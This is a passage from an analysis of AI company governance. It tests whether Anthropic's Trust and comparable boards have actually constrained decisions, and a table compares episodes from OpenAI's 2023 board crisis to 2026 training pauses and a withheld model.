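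Anthropic has much better access to the evidence than its critics do. When Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The company could support this claim about what the Trust does with one dated example of a plan that changed because a trustee or a Trust director objected.

### The episodes compared

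| Episode | Who decided, as far as is known | Cost to the company | Part played by the formal body | Does it count for the form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Staff revolt and a threat to a valuation above $80 billion | Took the decision | Yes, but the reversal came within five days |
| The Trust's choice of directors, 2024–2026 | The Trust | Little | Chose directors, but left one seat empty from May 2026 until at least October | No, because the choices were not costly |
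| Removal of the pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic; the Trust directors' votes are unknown | None directly, since it removed a possible future cost | Consultation with the Trust is unconfirmed | No |
| Refusal to remove guardrails for the US government, 2026 | Anthropic; the individuals are unconfirmed | Designation as a supply-chain risk | Unconfirmed | Not on present evidence |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Anthropic; the individuals are unconfirmed | Several weeks of restricted training and testing | Unconfirmed | Not on present evidence |
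| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | OpenAI; the individuals are unconfirmed | Weeks of lost training | The safety committee's part is undocumented | Not on present evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | Lost sales, partly offset by other new models | The safety committee's part is undocumented | Not on present evidence |
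| Meta's delay of Muse, 2026 | Meta | Unknown | Meta has no such body | Not applicable |
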